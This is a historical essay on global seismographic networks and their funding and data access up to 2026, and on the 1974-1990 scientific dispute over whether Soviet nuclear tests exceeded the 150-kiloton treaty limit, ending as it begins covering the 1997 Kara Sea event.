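In October 1984 American universities founded IRIS, a consortium that would run seismic instruments and archives for its members. Its science plan of that year called for about 100 new stations, each able to record ground motion ranging from oscillations lasting hours to vibrations of about ten cycles a second. The stations were to have a dynamic range exceeding 120 decibels, a ratio of a million to one, and to send their data in real time. The plan led to the Global Seismographic Network, which IRIS and USGS have operated together since 1988.

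| | WWSSN | Digital upgrade of WWSSN stations | Global Seismographic Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stations | 1961 | 1980 | 1988 |
| Number of stations | 121 in all | 19 planned | 152 in 2025 |
| Original record | Photographic paper | Magnetic tape | Digital stream |
| Largest signal relative to smallest | Under 600 to 1 | About 65,000 to 1 | Over 1,000,000 to 1 |
| How records reached the data center | By mail | By mail | Almost all in real time |

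No single sensor covers the whole range, so each station has several. IRIS's *2015 Review Global Seismographic Network Briefing Book* (2015) gives an example from Matsushiro in Japan, where the WWSSN also had a station. In March 2011 the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake began less than 450 km away. The first waves drove the sensitive seismometers off scale, but a less sensitive instrument, built for strong shaking, recorded them in full. About three hours later, one of the sensitive seismometers clearly recorded surface waves that had gone the long way around the Earth.

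The Pentagon had a small part in the new network, paying for additional sensors to better record short-period waves, which help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. But the network did not depend on the Pentagon for its running costs. NSF paid for the stations that IRIS managed, and USGS paid for its own from a separate line in its budget, which the WWSSN's managers had requested without success in the 1970s.

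Having two operators also made it easier to find hosts. A foreign institution can deal with either the American government, through USGS, or the University of California, San Diego, where IRIS hired a group to run its stations. In 2015 that group ran 41 stations and USGS ran about 100, while 12 affiliated stations met the same standards with funding from other sources. The network had nearly achieved its intended spacing of about 20 degrees, or 2,200 km, on land, but it still had large gaps in the oceans, where the only sites are islands, many of them noisy.

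### Shared formats and free exchange

Other countries were building digital networks too. France, which had stayed out of the WWSSN, opened its Geoscope network in 1982 with instruments that recorded a broad range of periods. Without some agreement between countries, seismologists would have had to learn a different file format for each one, and several countries might have put stations on the same island.

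The International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks dealt with both problems. Any organization with more than one broadband station can join. Members agree to coordinate where they put stations and to make their data free and open. The federation's standard is continuous 24-bit recording with at least 20 measurements a second. Its common format, the Standard for Exchange of Earthquake Data, let researchers read files from different networks with the same software.

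The WWSSN's stations all used the same instruments, but members of the federation can use different ones as long as they publish each instrument's response curve. A computer then makes the correction that once took a person hours. This suits governments that want to buy their own equipment, but it makes the published curve as important as the recording, because an error in the curve makes the calculated ground motion wrong and may not be visible in the trace.

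In 2015 the federation's main worldwide network had 206 stations, and the Global Seismographic Network supplied 153 of them. Other contributors included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The exchange was international, but about three-quarters of its core stations still depended on two American agencies.

### Scanning the old films

The WWSSN's records are irreplaceable for the years before digital recording, when most nuclear tests took place. In July 2025 USGS released a large set of scanned film chips from 1962 to 1978, with no restrictions on their use. The scans cover 153 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more and 156 nuclear explosions (USGS, *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network Film Chip Scans*, 2025).

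The same description puts the release at about 3.7 million daily records, or 5 percent of the archive, but these figures cannot both be right. At about 260,000 sheets a year, the network would have made roughly 4 million in that whole period, so 3.7 million must be close to the size of the entire archive. The catalog page *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network* lists three batches of scans, of 26,824, about 1,000 and about 150,000 chips. They total about 178,000, or about 5 percent of 3.7 million.

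The project's staff chose the events together with government agencies and interested researchers. IRIS's *WWSSN Film Chips* describes an earlier stage of the project, when the collection had just over 30,000 chips and already included all 156 nuclear explosions but only 78 earthquakes. The selection is useful for studying known tests, but anyone looking for an unnoticed test would still have to go to the films, because 95 percent of the days are not online.

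Most of the chips were scanned at 3,200 dots per inch, which gives about 16 dots for each second of a short-period record. Software such as DigitSeis, by Ishii and Ishii, can trace the line in a scanned image and convert it into a series of numbers, but it cannot recover a signal that was too faint or too tangled to photograph. Thomas Lee has published an archive of waveforms digitized in this way. Adam Ringler and colleagues used the scans to check the calibration of the Albuquerque station and estimate its background noise. *World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network* (Peterson and Hutt, 2014), a guide based on an unpublished draft from the 1970s, provides the response curves for doing the same with other stations.

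Old seismic records become more valuable when a modern station operates at the same site. The Seismological Society of America describes a 2004 study that used repeating earthquakes and nuclear tests to look for changes in the rotation of the Earth's inner core. Such studies compare nearly identical events recorded decades apart at the same station, so a gap of a few years in the record can't be filled later.

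### Money and access in 2026

In 2023 IRIS merged with a similar consortium for satellite positioning to form the EarthScope Consortium. Its *National Geophysical Facility Proposal Summary* (2025) lists 152 stations in the Global Seismographic Network, 43 of them under EarthScope and 96 under USGS. The rest are presumably affiliated stations. In 2024 EarthScope and a government center in Uzbekistan built a new network station there.

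EarthScope's finances look fairly secure on paper. According to EarthScope Consortium's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), its income that year was $45.8 million, and it won a five-year agreement worth more than $200 million to run NSF's new National Geophysical Facility, which combines the seismic and positioning instruments. But it plans to spend about $4 million a year on renewing equipment worth $85 million to $90 million, so replacing everything once would take more than twenty years.

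The agreement still depends on annual budgets. For fiscal year 2026 the Trump administration proposed to cut the running costs of NSF's major facilities by 30 percent overall, but NSF's *Major Facilities Overview* shows a cut of only about 1 percent for the geophysical facility, from $39.5 million in 2024 to $39.0 million. NSF justified the smaller cut partly by the facility's usefulness for monitoring nuclear tests, the purpose for which ARPA had built the WWSSN before dropping it.

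The sums on the USGS side are smaller. The Department of the Interior (2024) requested $7.4 million for the Global Seismographic Network in fiscal year 2025. The 2026 request would have cut the survey's whole natural hazards budget from $196.1 million to $136.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the Department of the Interior (2025) said the request included money to operate the network's sites. Congress rejected the broader cuts and gave USGS $1.42 billion, $529 million more than the administration had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)*.

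The 2027 budget round is harsher for NSF. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $3.96 billion in regular funding, less than half of the $8.75 billion it received for 2026. A House bill would provide $7 billion, according to the American Geophysical Union (2026). That would still be a 20 percent cut, and it could affect even a long-term agreement with EarthScope.

In May 2026 NSF announced that it would dismantle another sensor network, the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $368 million system of instruments in the sea (Eos, 2026). NSF halted the work on 18 June after protests from scientists and members of Congress, but crews had already taken one array out of the water. NSF intends to put the array back after servicing, according to AIP's *The Week of June 22, 2026* (2026). The ocean network was in a much weaker position than the seismic one, because the 2026 budget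 request had marked it for a cut of 80 percent.

Access is changing too. EarthScope has moved its archive to Amazon's commercial cloud, where one research group used machine learning to make a new earthquake catalog from more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of seismic data. But large downloads from the cloud cost EarthScope money, and NSF wants figures on who uses the archive. In October 2026 EarthScope announced that downloads would require an account from 15 December. Teachers and occasional users objected, and on 2 December the National Geophysical Facility softened the rule in *Update to user authentication requirement and download quotas*. People will be able to download 1 gigabyte a day without an account and 1,000 gigabytes a day with one. Accounts are free, and *User authentication for NSF NGF data and product downloads* states that anyone may have one.

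One gigabyte is little data for a modern laboratory but enough to examine a single event. At the federation's minimum standard, one station's record of motion in three directions takes up about 16 megabytes a day before compression, so the anonymous allowance covers one day of records from roughly sixty stations. Users who want more can also get it anonymously from Amazon, which began hosting a free copy of part of the archive in September 2026. The copy requires no account and, according to *NSF NGF data are now part of the AWS Open Data Sponsorship*, includes the two main groups of stations in the Global Seismographic Network. Scientists can therefore still study most of the successor network's data as privately as they could study the WWSSN films, though this now depends partly on Amazon's willingness to pay for the storage.

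## The dispute over Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit, 1974 to 1990

The WWSSN was already short of money when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. The treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kt, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The choice of that limit had little to do with monitoring. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kt and Nixon first proposed 100 kt, but Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150 kt. Stations outside the Soviet Union could easily detect explosions of these sizes, but the treaty created the new problem of measuring their yields accurately.

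Both sides tested large warheads before the limit took effect at the end of March 1976. The treaty required each government to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. These yields would have given Western seismologists the ground truth they lacked, but the exchange was to happen only on ratification. President Carter wanted a complete ban instead and withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Both governments said they were observing the limit, but they did not exchange the data until June 1988.

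As soon as the limit took effect, the Air Force Technical Applications Center began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and the Reagan administration told Congress of "likely" violations. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said in a television interview that there was significant evidence of violations. Some supporters of the charge estimated the yields at 260 to 800 kt, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*.

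### Why an explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada

Seismologists convert a magnitude into a yield with an equation of the form

mb = A + B log₁₀ Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. They find A and B from explosions whose yields they know. The American government derived its equation from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept its values of A and B secret.

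Both of those sites lie above unusually hot rock. The deep rock under Nevada may even be partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of P-waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that lets more of the energy through. So an explosion there has a higher mb at distant stations than one of the same yield in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference the magnitude bias.

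Suppose that a Soviet test has an mb of 6.1. One version of the Nevada relation is mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, so

log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, and Y is about 490 kt.

A relation that seismologists later found for the Soviet site is mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so

log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.20, and Y is about 158 kt.

The first equation gives a yield of more than three times the limit, but the second gives one so close to the limit that the measurement cannot show whether the test exceeded it.

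Seismologists have published several versions of both relations. For the same magnitude, the Nevada equation in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives about 470 kt, and one quoted by the National Academies gives about 390 kt. The equation for the Soviet site in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives 113 kt. Part of the variation probably arises because researchers average station readings differently, and an equation fits only magnitudes calculated in the same way as those used to derive it. But with any of these equations, applying the Nevada relation to a Soviet test multiplies its estimated yield by at least 2.5.

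The government had encountered this problem in its own Long Shot test, an 80 kt Vela Uniform explosion in the Aleutian Islands for which the Nevada formula gave 300 kt. In the early 1970s Jack Evernden and John Filson showed the bias in studies that the Defense Department sponsored and cleared for publication. The government did not accept the result until 1977, when the Air Force center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed correcting.

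The simplest correction is to subtract the bias from a Soviet test's magnitude before using the Nevada equation. The panel chose a bias of 0.2 magnitude units, although Evernden and Marsh say the evidence already supported at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. The table applies their Nevada equation, log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95, to the same test of mb 6.1.

| Correction | Corrected mb | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
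| None (official practice before 1977) | 6.10 | about 470 kt |
| 0.20 (official choice in 1977) | 5.90 | about 270 kt |
| 0.35 (Evernden and Marsh's lower value) | 5.75 | about 170 kt |
| 0.45 (their preferred value for Semipalatinsk) | 5.65 | about 130 kt |

The panel chose a low figure for the correction because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. But a small correction also makes legal tests near the limit look illegal, so the figure was sensible for flagging possible violations but a poor basis for a public accusation.

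The government changed its official position again in the mid-1980s. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told a House intelligence subcommittee in May 1986 that the change was recent. Officials censored his testimony before releasing it, so Evernden and Marsh had to guess at the missing words when they quoted it. They wrote in August 1987 that the government was only then moving toward the proper correction. The government continued to allege "likely" Soviet violations for several years after the change.

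### What a single high estimate can prove

Even with the right equation, identical explosions produce different yield estimates. American officials described the uncertainty of their method as a factor of two, meaning that the estimate for a 150 kt Soviet test had a 95 percent chance of falling between 75 and 300 kt. A little over half of such estimates would fall between 118 and 190 kt. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kt, about half of its tests will therefore appear to break the limit.

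Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to review the evidence. The office's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have estimated yields above 150 kt, depending on the method. The same methods gave about as many American tests estimated yields above the limit. All the estimates, Soviet and American, lay within the scatter expected if neither country had exceeded 150 kt.

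Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told two Senate committees in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kt might "with 95 percent probability" have a true yield as high as 300 kt or as low as 75 kt. The 95 percent refers to the whole range, though a listener could easily have concluded that 300 kt was likely. Van der Vink and Paine put the chance that a 300 kt explosion would measure 150 kt or less at under one in forty. A Soviet planner who fired such a device ran an equal risk that the Americans would measure it at 600 kt or more.

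That argument applies only to random error, which changes from test to test. An error in the site correction is systematic and shifts every estimate in the same direction. In principle a government that knew its own yields could work out its opponent's systematic error and exploit it. But the American error made Soviet tests look larger than they were, so it gave the Soviet Union no extra room to cheat.

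Seismologists can reduce the random part by combining different kinds of wave. If each of n independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the factor for their average is

F = K^(1/√n).

Combining two methods that each estimate yield to within a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, and correcting that requires explosions of known yield at the test site. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that most seismologists thought a factor of 1.5 was already possible for large Soviet tests. The U.S. government still quoted a factor of two, partly because its standard method used only P-waves.

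### The critics' evidence and the records they used

Lynn Sykes, who had tested Wilson's theory of transform faults with WWSSN films in the 1960s, became one of the most persistent critics of the charge. He and Evernden argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1982 article in *Scientific American*, that seismologists could verify a ban on all explosions above about 1 kt. He and Inés Cifuentes addressed the 150 kt limit in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984). They found that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kt, as would be expected if the country was testing right up to the limit.

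The differences in rock that weaken P-waves, such as the heat of the rock under Nevada, hardly affect surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds, so a single equation can convert Ms into yield for explosions in hard rock anywhere. Evernden and Marsh applied such an equation to 33 Soviet tests whose magnitudes Sykes and Cifuentes had measured. The uncorrected Nevada equation for mb gave yields three to four times larger than the surface waves did. The two sets of yields agreed when Evernden and Marsh subtracted 0.45 from the mb of tests at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 from those at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic.

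A separate calculation used only P-waves. Hot rock slows and weakens these waves, so their delay at a station can be used to estimate how much amplitude they have lost. Soviet seismologists had for decades published the arrival times of earthquake waves at their standard stations, including one at Semipalatinsk. Evernden used these bulletins to calculate a bias of 0.45, the same figure he got from surface waves. The bulletins thus helped to answer an American accusation, though the Soviet Union kept its seismograms from foreign researchers.

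Surface waves could also give misleading yield estimates, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock. The rock then slips a little, as in an earthquake, and produces surface waves that add to the explosion's or partly cancel them. Sykes and Cifuentes restricted their calibration to tests where this effect was small. Richards's *My publications post 1987, on seismological methods of explosion monitoring* describes a later study with Göran Ekström as showing that surface waves are "a very poor basis" for estimating yield. The critics' conclusion held up better than the surface-wave method used in one of their main papers.

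A better method used Lg waves, which are trapped in the Earth's crust and can travel thousands of kilometers across a continent. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated the yields of 96 explosions at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union fired its largest tests after 1976. A seismic array in Norway, about 4,000 km away, had recorded many of the Lg waves. Lg measurements at one good station could be about as precise as an mb averaged over 50 to 100 stations around the world.

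The Lg waves also showed that the bias varied within Shagan River. For explosions with equally strong Lg waves, mb was about 0.145 lower in the northeast than in the southwest. A single equation for the whole area would make a test in the northeast look about a third smaller than the same test in the southwest, so Sykes divided the area into three parts and corrected each separately.

Sykes based his calculations on data that anyone could obtain. He recomputed the magnitudes of Soviet tests from readings gathered by the International Seismological Centre and the US Geological Survey, using 80 to 100 stations for the larger tests. He also corrected for stations that always read high or low, so the magnitudes depended little on which stations he included. American and Soviet scientists had argued in 1959 over which stations to include when measuring the Blanca test.

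Some of his work required the seismograms themselves. For a 1.1 kt Soviet explosion in salt at Azgir, near the Caspian Sea, in 1966, he measured records from 16 stations and found clear P-waves at many of the better WWSSN sites. But printed tables of readings mattered more in this dispute than film, because a researcher could get a good average magnitude from the tables without looking at a trace. Researchers still needed the seismograms for tests too small or too unusual for a routine reading.

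By 1991 Sykes had estimated the yields of 66 explosions by combining P-waves and Lg waves. Five tests between 1976 and the middle of 1988 had estimated yields above the limit, of 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kt. All were close enough to 150 kt that scatter in the estimates could explain the excess. Sykes concluded that the tests were consistent with compliance, but admitted that his estimates could not rule out an excess of 10 percent or less. The method could recognize a larger one. He estimated 193 kt for a test in July 1973, before the limit applied, and was confident that it had exceeded 150 kt.

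### The officials' case

Some evidence seemed to support the accusers. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later, which could suggest that the Soviet government was testing how much it could get away with. Even with their preferred correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kt for the five largest tests. They thought the rock or a slight error in the equation probably explained the excess over 150 kt, but they had not shown this.

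Officials could also correctly point out that nobody in the West had calibrated the Soviet site. The critics calculated the bias from the properties of rock and from explosions elsewhere. Barker told the Senate that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet tests, only extrapolations from distant geological settings. An official who expected the Soviet Union to cheat if it could might reasonably want stronger evidence before trusting the treaty.

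Some seismologists publicly supported the charge of Soviet violations. Ralph Alewine of DARPA (formerly ARPA) and Thomas Bache made their case in 1983 in *Eos*, the newspaper of the American Geophysical Union, and debated Sykes and Evernden in letters to *Science*. Lewis (2007), in *Seismology, Schmeizology*, writes that the argument was mainly about which equation to use for the Soviet site. Lewis considers the case against Alewine and Bache complete and treats them with contempt, but they did expose their reasoning to open criticism. Politicians and advocates were often less careful. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact.

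The administration also had secret information that outsiders could not see. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that "the totality of evidence" strengthened the earlier findings. Intelligence reports may have pointed to larger warheads than the seismic data did. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel concluded that seismic evidence was the most reliable basis for estimating yields.

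People with access to secret data also disagreed with one another. Internal studies at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found no evidence of Soviet cheating, according to letters from Michael May, one of its senior scientists. The laboratory's director repeated that assessment to Congress in 1985, and in 1987 Milo Nordyke, who led its treaty verification program, testified that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with the limit. Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union, so its findings are stronger evidence against the charge than another article by the charge's usual critics would have been.

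When a House committee asked Burns to explain the finding, he said the aim was to verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "Right now we don't have that," he continued, and he gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. He was treating a lack of proof of Soviet compliance as evidence of violations, when uncertain measurements could at most have justified saying that the treaty was hard to verify.

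### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Private scientists then set out to collect some of the missing data. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near the Soviet test site. According to Physics Today, American scientists had spent the early 1980s building contacts with Soviet colleagues such as Yevgeny Velikhov, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power made bolder projects possible.

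The agreement provided for three temporary stations around the test site, and NRDC paid a team from the University of California at San Diego to work at them. In June 1987 the parties agreed to move the stations and to add two more from 1988. American negotiators had struggled since the late 1950s to agree with Moscow on control posts inside the Soviet Union. NRDC, a private group, obtained a few by treating them as scientific cooperation.

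The instruments could not be used to settle the argument about yields at once, because Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and did not resume it until February 1987. For the first months, the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. They recorded earthquakes and background noise, and Soviet crews set off chemical explosions of known size to help calibrate the area. An explosion of only 10 tons, 255 km away, is clearly visible on one record, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

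Such records showed that the region's rock carried high-frequency waves well, which mattered for detecting very small tests. Seismologists still disagreed about how far they could generalize from a few stations near one site to the whole Soviet Union. The stations were more directly useful for the 150 kt dispute, because if they recorded P-waves from distant earthquakes, researchers could compare the amplitudes with those recorded in Nevada and measure the bias. Evernden and Marsh called this the ideal technique and hoped that the San Diego team would get the data.

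The American government's response was inconsistent. In July 1986 several agencies suggested in a joint report that stations inside the Soviet Union were a possible area for cooperation. A year later members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations there. The Soviet Union seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing data from such stations with its preferred method "would serve no practical purpose", and also complained that there were too few data to support the accuracy claimed for seismology.

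Christopher Paine worked for NRDC, so he and van der Vink are not neutral about this episode, but the contradiction appears in the printed record of the hearing. The American government had also turned down an earlier chance to put a station in the Soviet Union. In 1979 its delegation proposed one at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet side accepted a few months later. By then Washington had restricted technology exports because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment.

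The private stations led to a more permanent joint program, which the university consortium IRIS and the US Geological Survey set up with the Soviet Academy in April 1988. By 1993 it had 11 stations working in the former Soviet Union, including one at Obninsk, and 7 more under construction.

### The joint tests of 1988

President Reagan wanted to measure yields with a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten meters from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. Officials said the method would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kt.

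CORRTEX could also be inaccurate. For a test near 150 kt, an error of one meter in the distance between the device and the crushed part of the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the Soviet site had been calibrated. Administration witnesses told Congress that the study was flawed. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked them for technical evidence, they gave none, and the chairman printed a rebuke at the front of the hearing record.

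CORRTEX also needs advance notice and the host's cooperation, so it cannot detect a secret test. Critics suspected that this was part of its appeal. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban, confirmed in 1988 that some people in the government regarded its limitations "as virtues", because talks about it would delay a complete ban. Other officials may have preferred CORRTEX because it measured an explosion from ten meters away rather than from several thousand kilometers.

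The two governments tried both approaches in the Joint Verification Experiment, which consisted of one nuclear explosion in each country, with a planned yield of 100 to 150 kt and scientists from the other side present. When negotiators discussed the plan in November 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Hold Joint Nuclear Tests* reported that the Americans would demonstrate CORRTEX in Kazakhstan and the Soviet team its preferred method in Nevada.

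| | Nevada, 17 August 1988 | Shagan River, 14 September 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site measurements | about 155 to 163 kt | 115 kt (American), 122 kt (Soviet) |
| Estimate from seismic waves | 140 kt (Soviet) | 113 kt (Sykes and Ekström) |

The Nevada result was embarrassing because CORRTEX had put the American test above the 150 kt limit, according to the *Washington Post*. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant seismic stations had measured it at 140 kt, as planned. The State Department replied that the test had complied with the treaty, and it was probably right. As the critics had argued for years about Soviet tests, a reading above the limit does not prove a violation when the uncertainty is large, and the CORRTEX reading of 160 kt had an uncertainty of 30 percent.

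The Soviet explosion was a better test of the dispute, because its yield was measured at the site and outsiders already had equations for estimating it. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used calibration curves that predated the experiment and obtained 113 kt. Sykes's 1991 equation gives an mb of about 6.1 for an explosion of the measured yield, the same magnitude as in the earlier example. For that magnitude, the uncorrected Nevada equation gives a yield of more than 450 kt.

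The close agreement could have been partly luck, since it came from a single explosion and the seismic estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at 68 percent confidence, or roughly 88 to 145 kt. Even so, the result was hard to reconcile with the 1977 correction, which would have put the yield at more than 250 kt.

Even this check depended on leaks, because neither government formally published the on-site yields. The figures for the Soviet test came from a *New York Times* article of 30 October 1988. The two governments also exchanged yields for five earlier tests each, but the American government refused to release the Soviet numbers. An NRDC scientist said in a sworn statement that, according to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Moscow was willing to publish them. NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for the data, but the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

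In 1989 Soviet scientists supplied more ground truth by publishing information on 96 explosions from 1961 to 1972 in a Moscow journal. Because the Soviet side, which was accused of violating the limit, had chosen what to publish, Sykes derived a magnitude-yield relation without the new figures and then compared them with it. For two tests in late 1972, the journal gave yields of 165 and 140 kt, and he calculated 154 and 138 kt. The Soviet figures could not have been far wrong unless the calibration from explosions in other countries was wrong by the same amount.

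### How independent were the critics?

Most of the scientists who disputed the charge had worked with the government or received its funding. Vela Uniform had helped pay for Sykes's research on the ocean ridges, and he had served on the American negotiating team in 1974. The Air Force funded his 1991 report. Evernden worked for the US Geological Survey, and his co-author Gerald Marsh worked for Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department. ARPA or the Air Force had long supported Richards, and in 1994 he presented an official American paper at test-ban talks in Geneva.

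Like Archambeau, the seismologist whom Barth interviewed, they still disagreed with officials. Richards criticized officials who dismissed seismology, writing of one dispute in 1990 that "some people in high places really are scoundrels". He later completed a twenty-year project for the Air Force to preserve Soviet records of nuclear explosions, so his criticism evidently did not end his government work. Senior academics with permanent posts could take such risks more easily than young researchers on short grants. The surviving record covers the people who spoke out, so we know little about anyone who kept quiet to protect a contract.

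Control of information affected independence more than funding did. Sykes and Cifuentes could measure magnitudes from open data and publish in a scientific journal. But officials kept the government's own equation secret, removed words from Richards's testimony and withheld the yields that would have provided the best test. The Air Force also reviewed Sykes's 1991 contract report before releasing it, so his journal articles were stronger examples of an independent check.

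The critics had political views as well. Sykes has spent more than fifty years trying to end nuclear testing, and Richards and Evernden also argued that seismologists could verify stricter limits. Their methods and predictions are therefore a better basis for judging their work than any claim to neutrality. The best outside support for Sykes's figures comes from Ringdal and Marshall, who calibrated their yields with a single Soviet explosion that left a crater in 1965. For large tests at Shagan River, the two sets of yields agreed to within about 15 percent.

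The congressional study was not entirely separate from the critics. Gregory van der Vink directed it and later wrote with Paine about how officials had misused the science. Sykes and Richards sat on its advisory panel, and Richards says he drafted part of it. But the panel also included Bache, scientists from the weapons laboratories and a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, and Alewine took part in the workshop on yields. The panel did not have to endorse the report, so its membership shows only that both sides were consulted.

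### How much the evidence changed policy

The seismic evidence slowly changed the government's numbers. The Air Force center accepted half of the necessary correction in 1977, about six years after Evernden and Filson's paper, and the government had raised its figure again by 1986. Both changes came from within the government, with help from people who had access to secret data. Open publications probably made the old figures harder to defend, but no released document shows how much weight officials gave those publications.

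Congressional hearings let critics challenge the charge of Soviet violations and forced officials to explain it in public. Sykes told Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory that he took part in at least five. In February 1990 the Bush administration's first report on Soviet compliance stopped calling violations likely and said that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. The new wording allowed that the evidence might have been wrong, but it did not retract the charge. The change came after the joint experiment and while relations with Moscow were rapidly improving, so it cannot be credited to the scientists alone.

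The treaty followed the administration's preferences more than the critics'. Reagan had demanded on-site measurement before ratification, and the Soviet Union agreed to it. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that Moscow had accepted this to avoid offending Washington while the two sides negotiated cuts in nuclear missiles and conventional forces. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it came into force on 11 December.

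Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was largely a way of delaying a complete test ban. Their argument fits Gaffney's account and the White House's refusal of new stations, but it gives too little weight to officials who sincerely distrusted Soviet promises and uncalibrated formulas. Better yield estimates did not persuade the Reagan or Bush administrations to stop testing, because both wanted new tests for reasons unrelated to Soviet compliance. The United States kept testing until Congress imposed a moratorium in the autumn of 1992. In Kazakhstan, a protest movement formed after two underground tests leaked radioactive material in February 1989, and the last Soviet test there took place that October.

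## Outside checks on claims of secret tests, 1996 to 2026

In September 1996 the five established nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The earlier dispute over the 150 kt limit was about the size of Soviet explosions that everyone agreed had happened. Under a complete ban, American officials have accused Russia and China over events so weak that seismologists can struggle to tell whether there was an explosion.

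The treaty is still not in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. According to CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organization in Vienna, 307 of the 337 facilities planned for its International Monitoring System (IMS) are working. The plan includes 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which send records of particular events on request. Other facilities detect sound in the oceans and the air or sample the air for radioactive material.

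### Who may see the treaty network's data

Most of the primary stations are arrays. Adding the signals of N instruments can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by up to √N, so an array of 16 can detect signals about four times weaker than a single instrument can. Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the real gain is somewhat smaller.

The data go to an international center, where computers match the signals from different stations and analysts check the results. The center then issues a bulletin that gives each event's place, time and magnitude. It is not allowed to say whether an event was an earthquake or an explosion, so each government judges that for itself. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, recalls that the United States was among the countries that insisted on this rule.

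The treaty entitles governments, but not scientists, to the data. The center must supply any national data center that asks, and in the 1990s each government decided what to pass on. Researchers in many countries could get the seismograms, but most American researchers could not. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American data center, had said for more than two years that it would release the unclassified records. By late 1997 it had released those from only three stations, all in the United States. Researchers can now also apply to the CTBTO through its virtual Data Exploitation Centre, but they have to describe a project and sign an agreement.

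The open networks require at most a free account. To get IMS data, scientists need the consent of a government or of an organization that governments control, and one of those governments may have made the claim they want to check. American seismologists avoided this problem in 1997 because a station outside the treaty network had recorded the event they were studying.

### The Kara Sea event of 16 August 1997

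Early that Saturday, instruments in northern Europe recorded a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its test site. Twelve days later the *Washington Times* reported that American officials suspected a nuclear test of 100 to 1,000 tons. The only scientist it quoted by name was Ralph Alewine, who directed the Pentagon's office for nuclear treaties at the time and had supported the earlier charge about the 150 kt limit.

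The officials had some reason for suspicion. Satellite images had shown trucks and helicopters at the site, and crews stringing cables for measuring equipment. Russia said it was working on subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives blow apart nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The treaty allows these, and the United States conducted two in 1997. Preparations for such experiments probably look much like those for a nuclear explosion.

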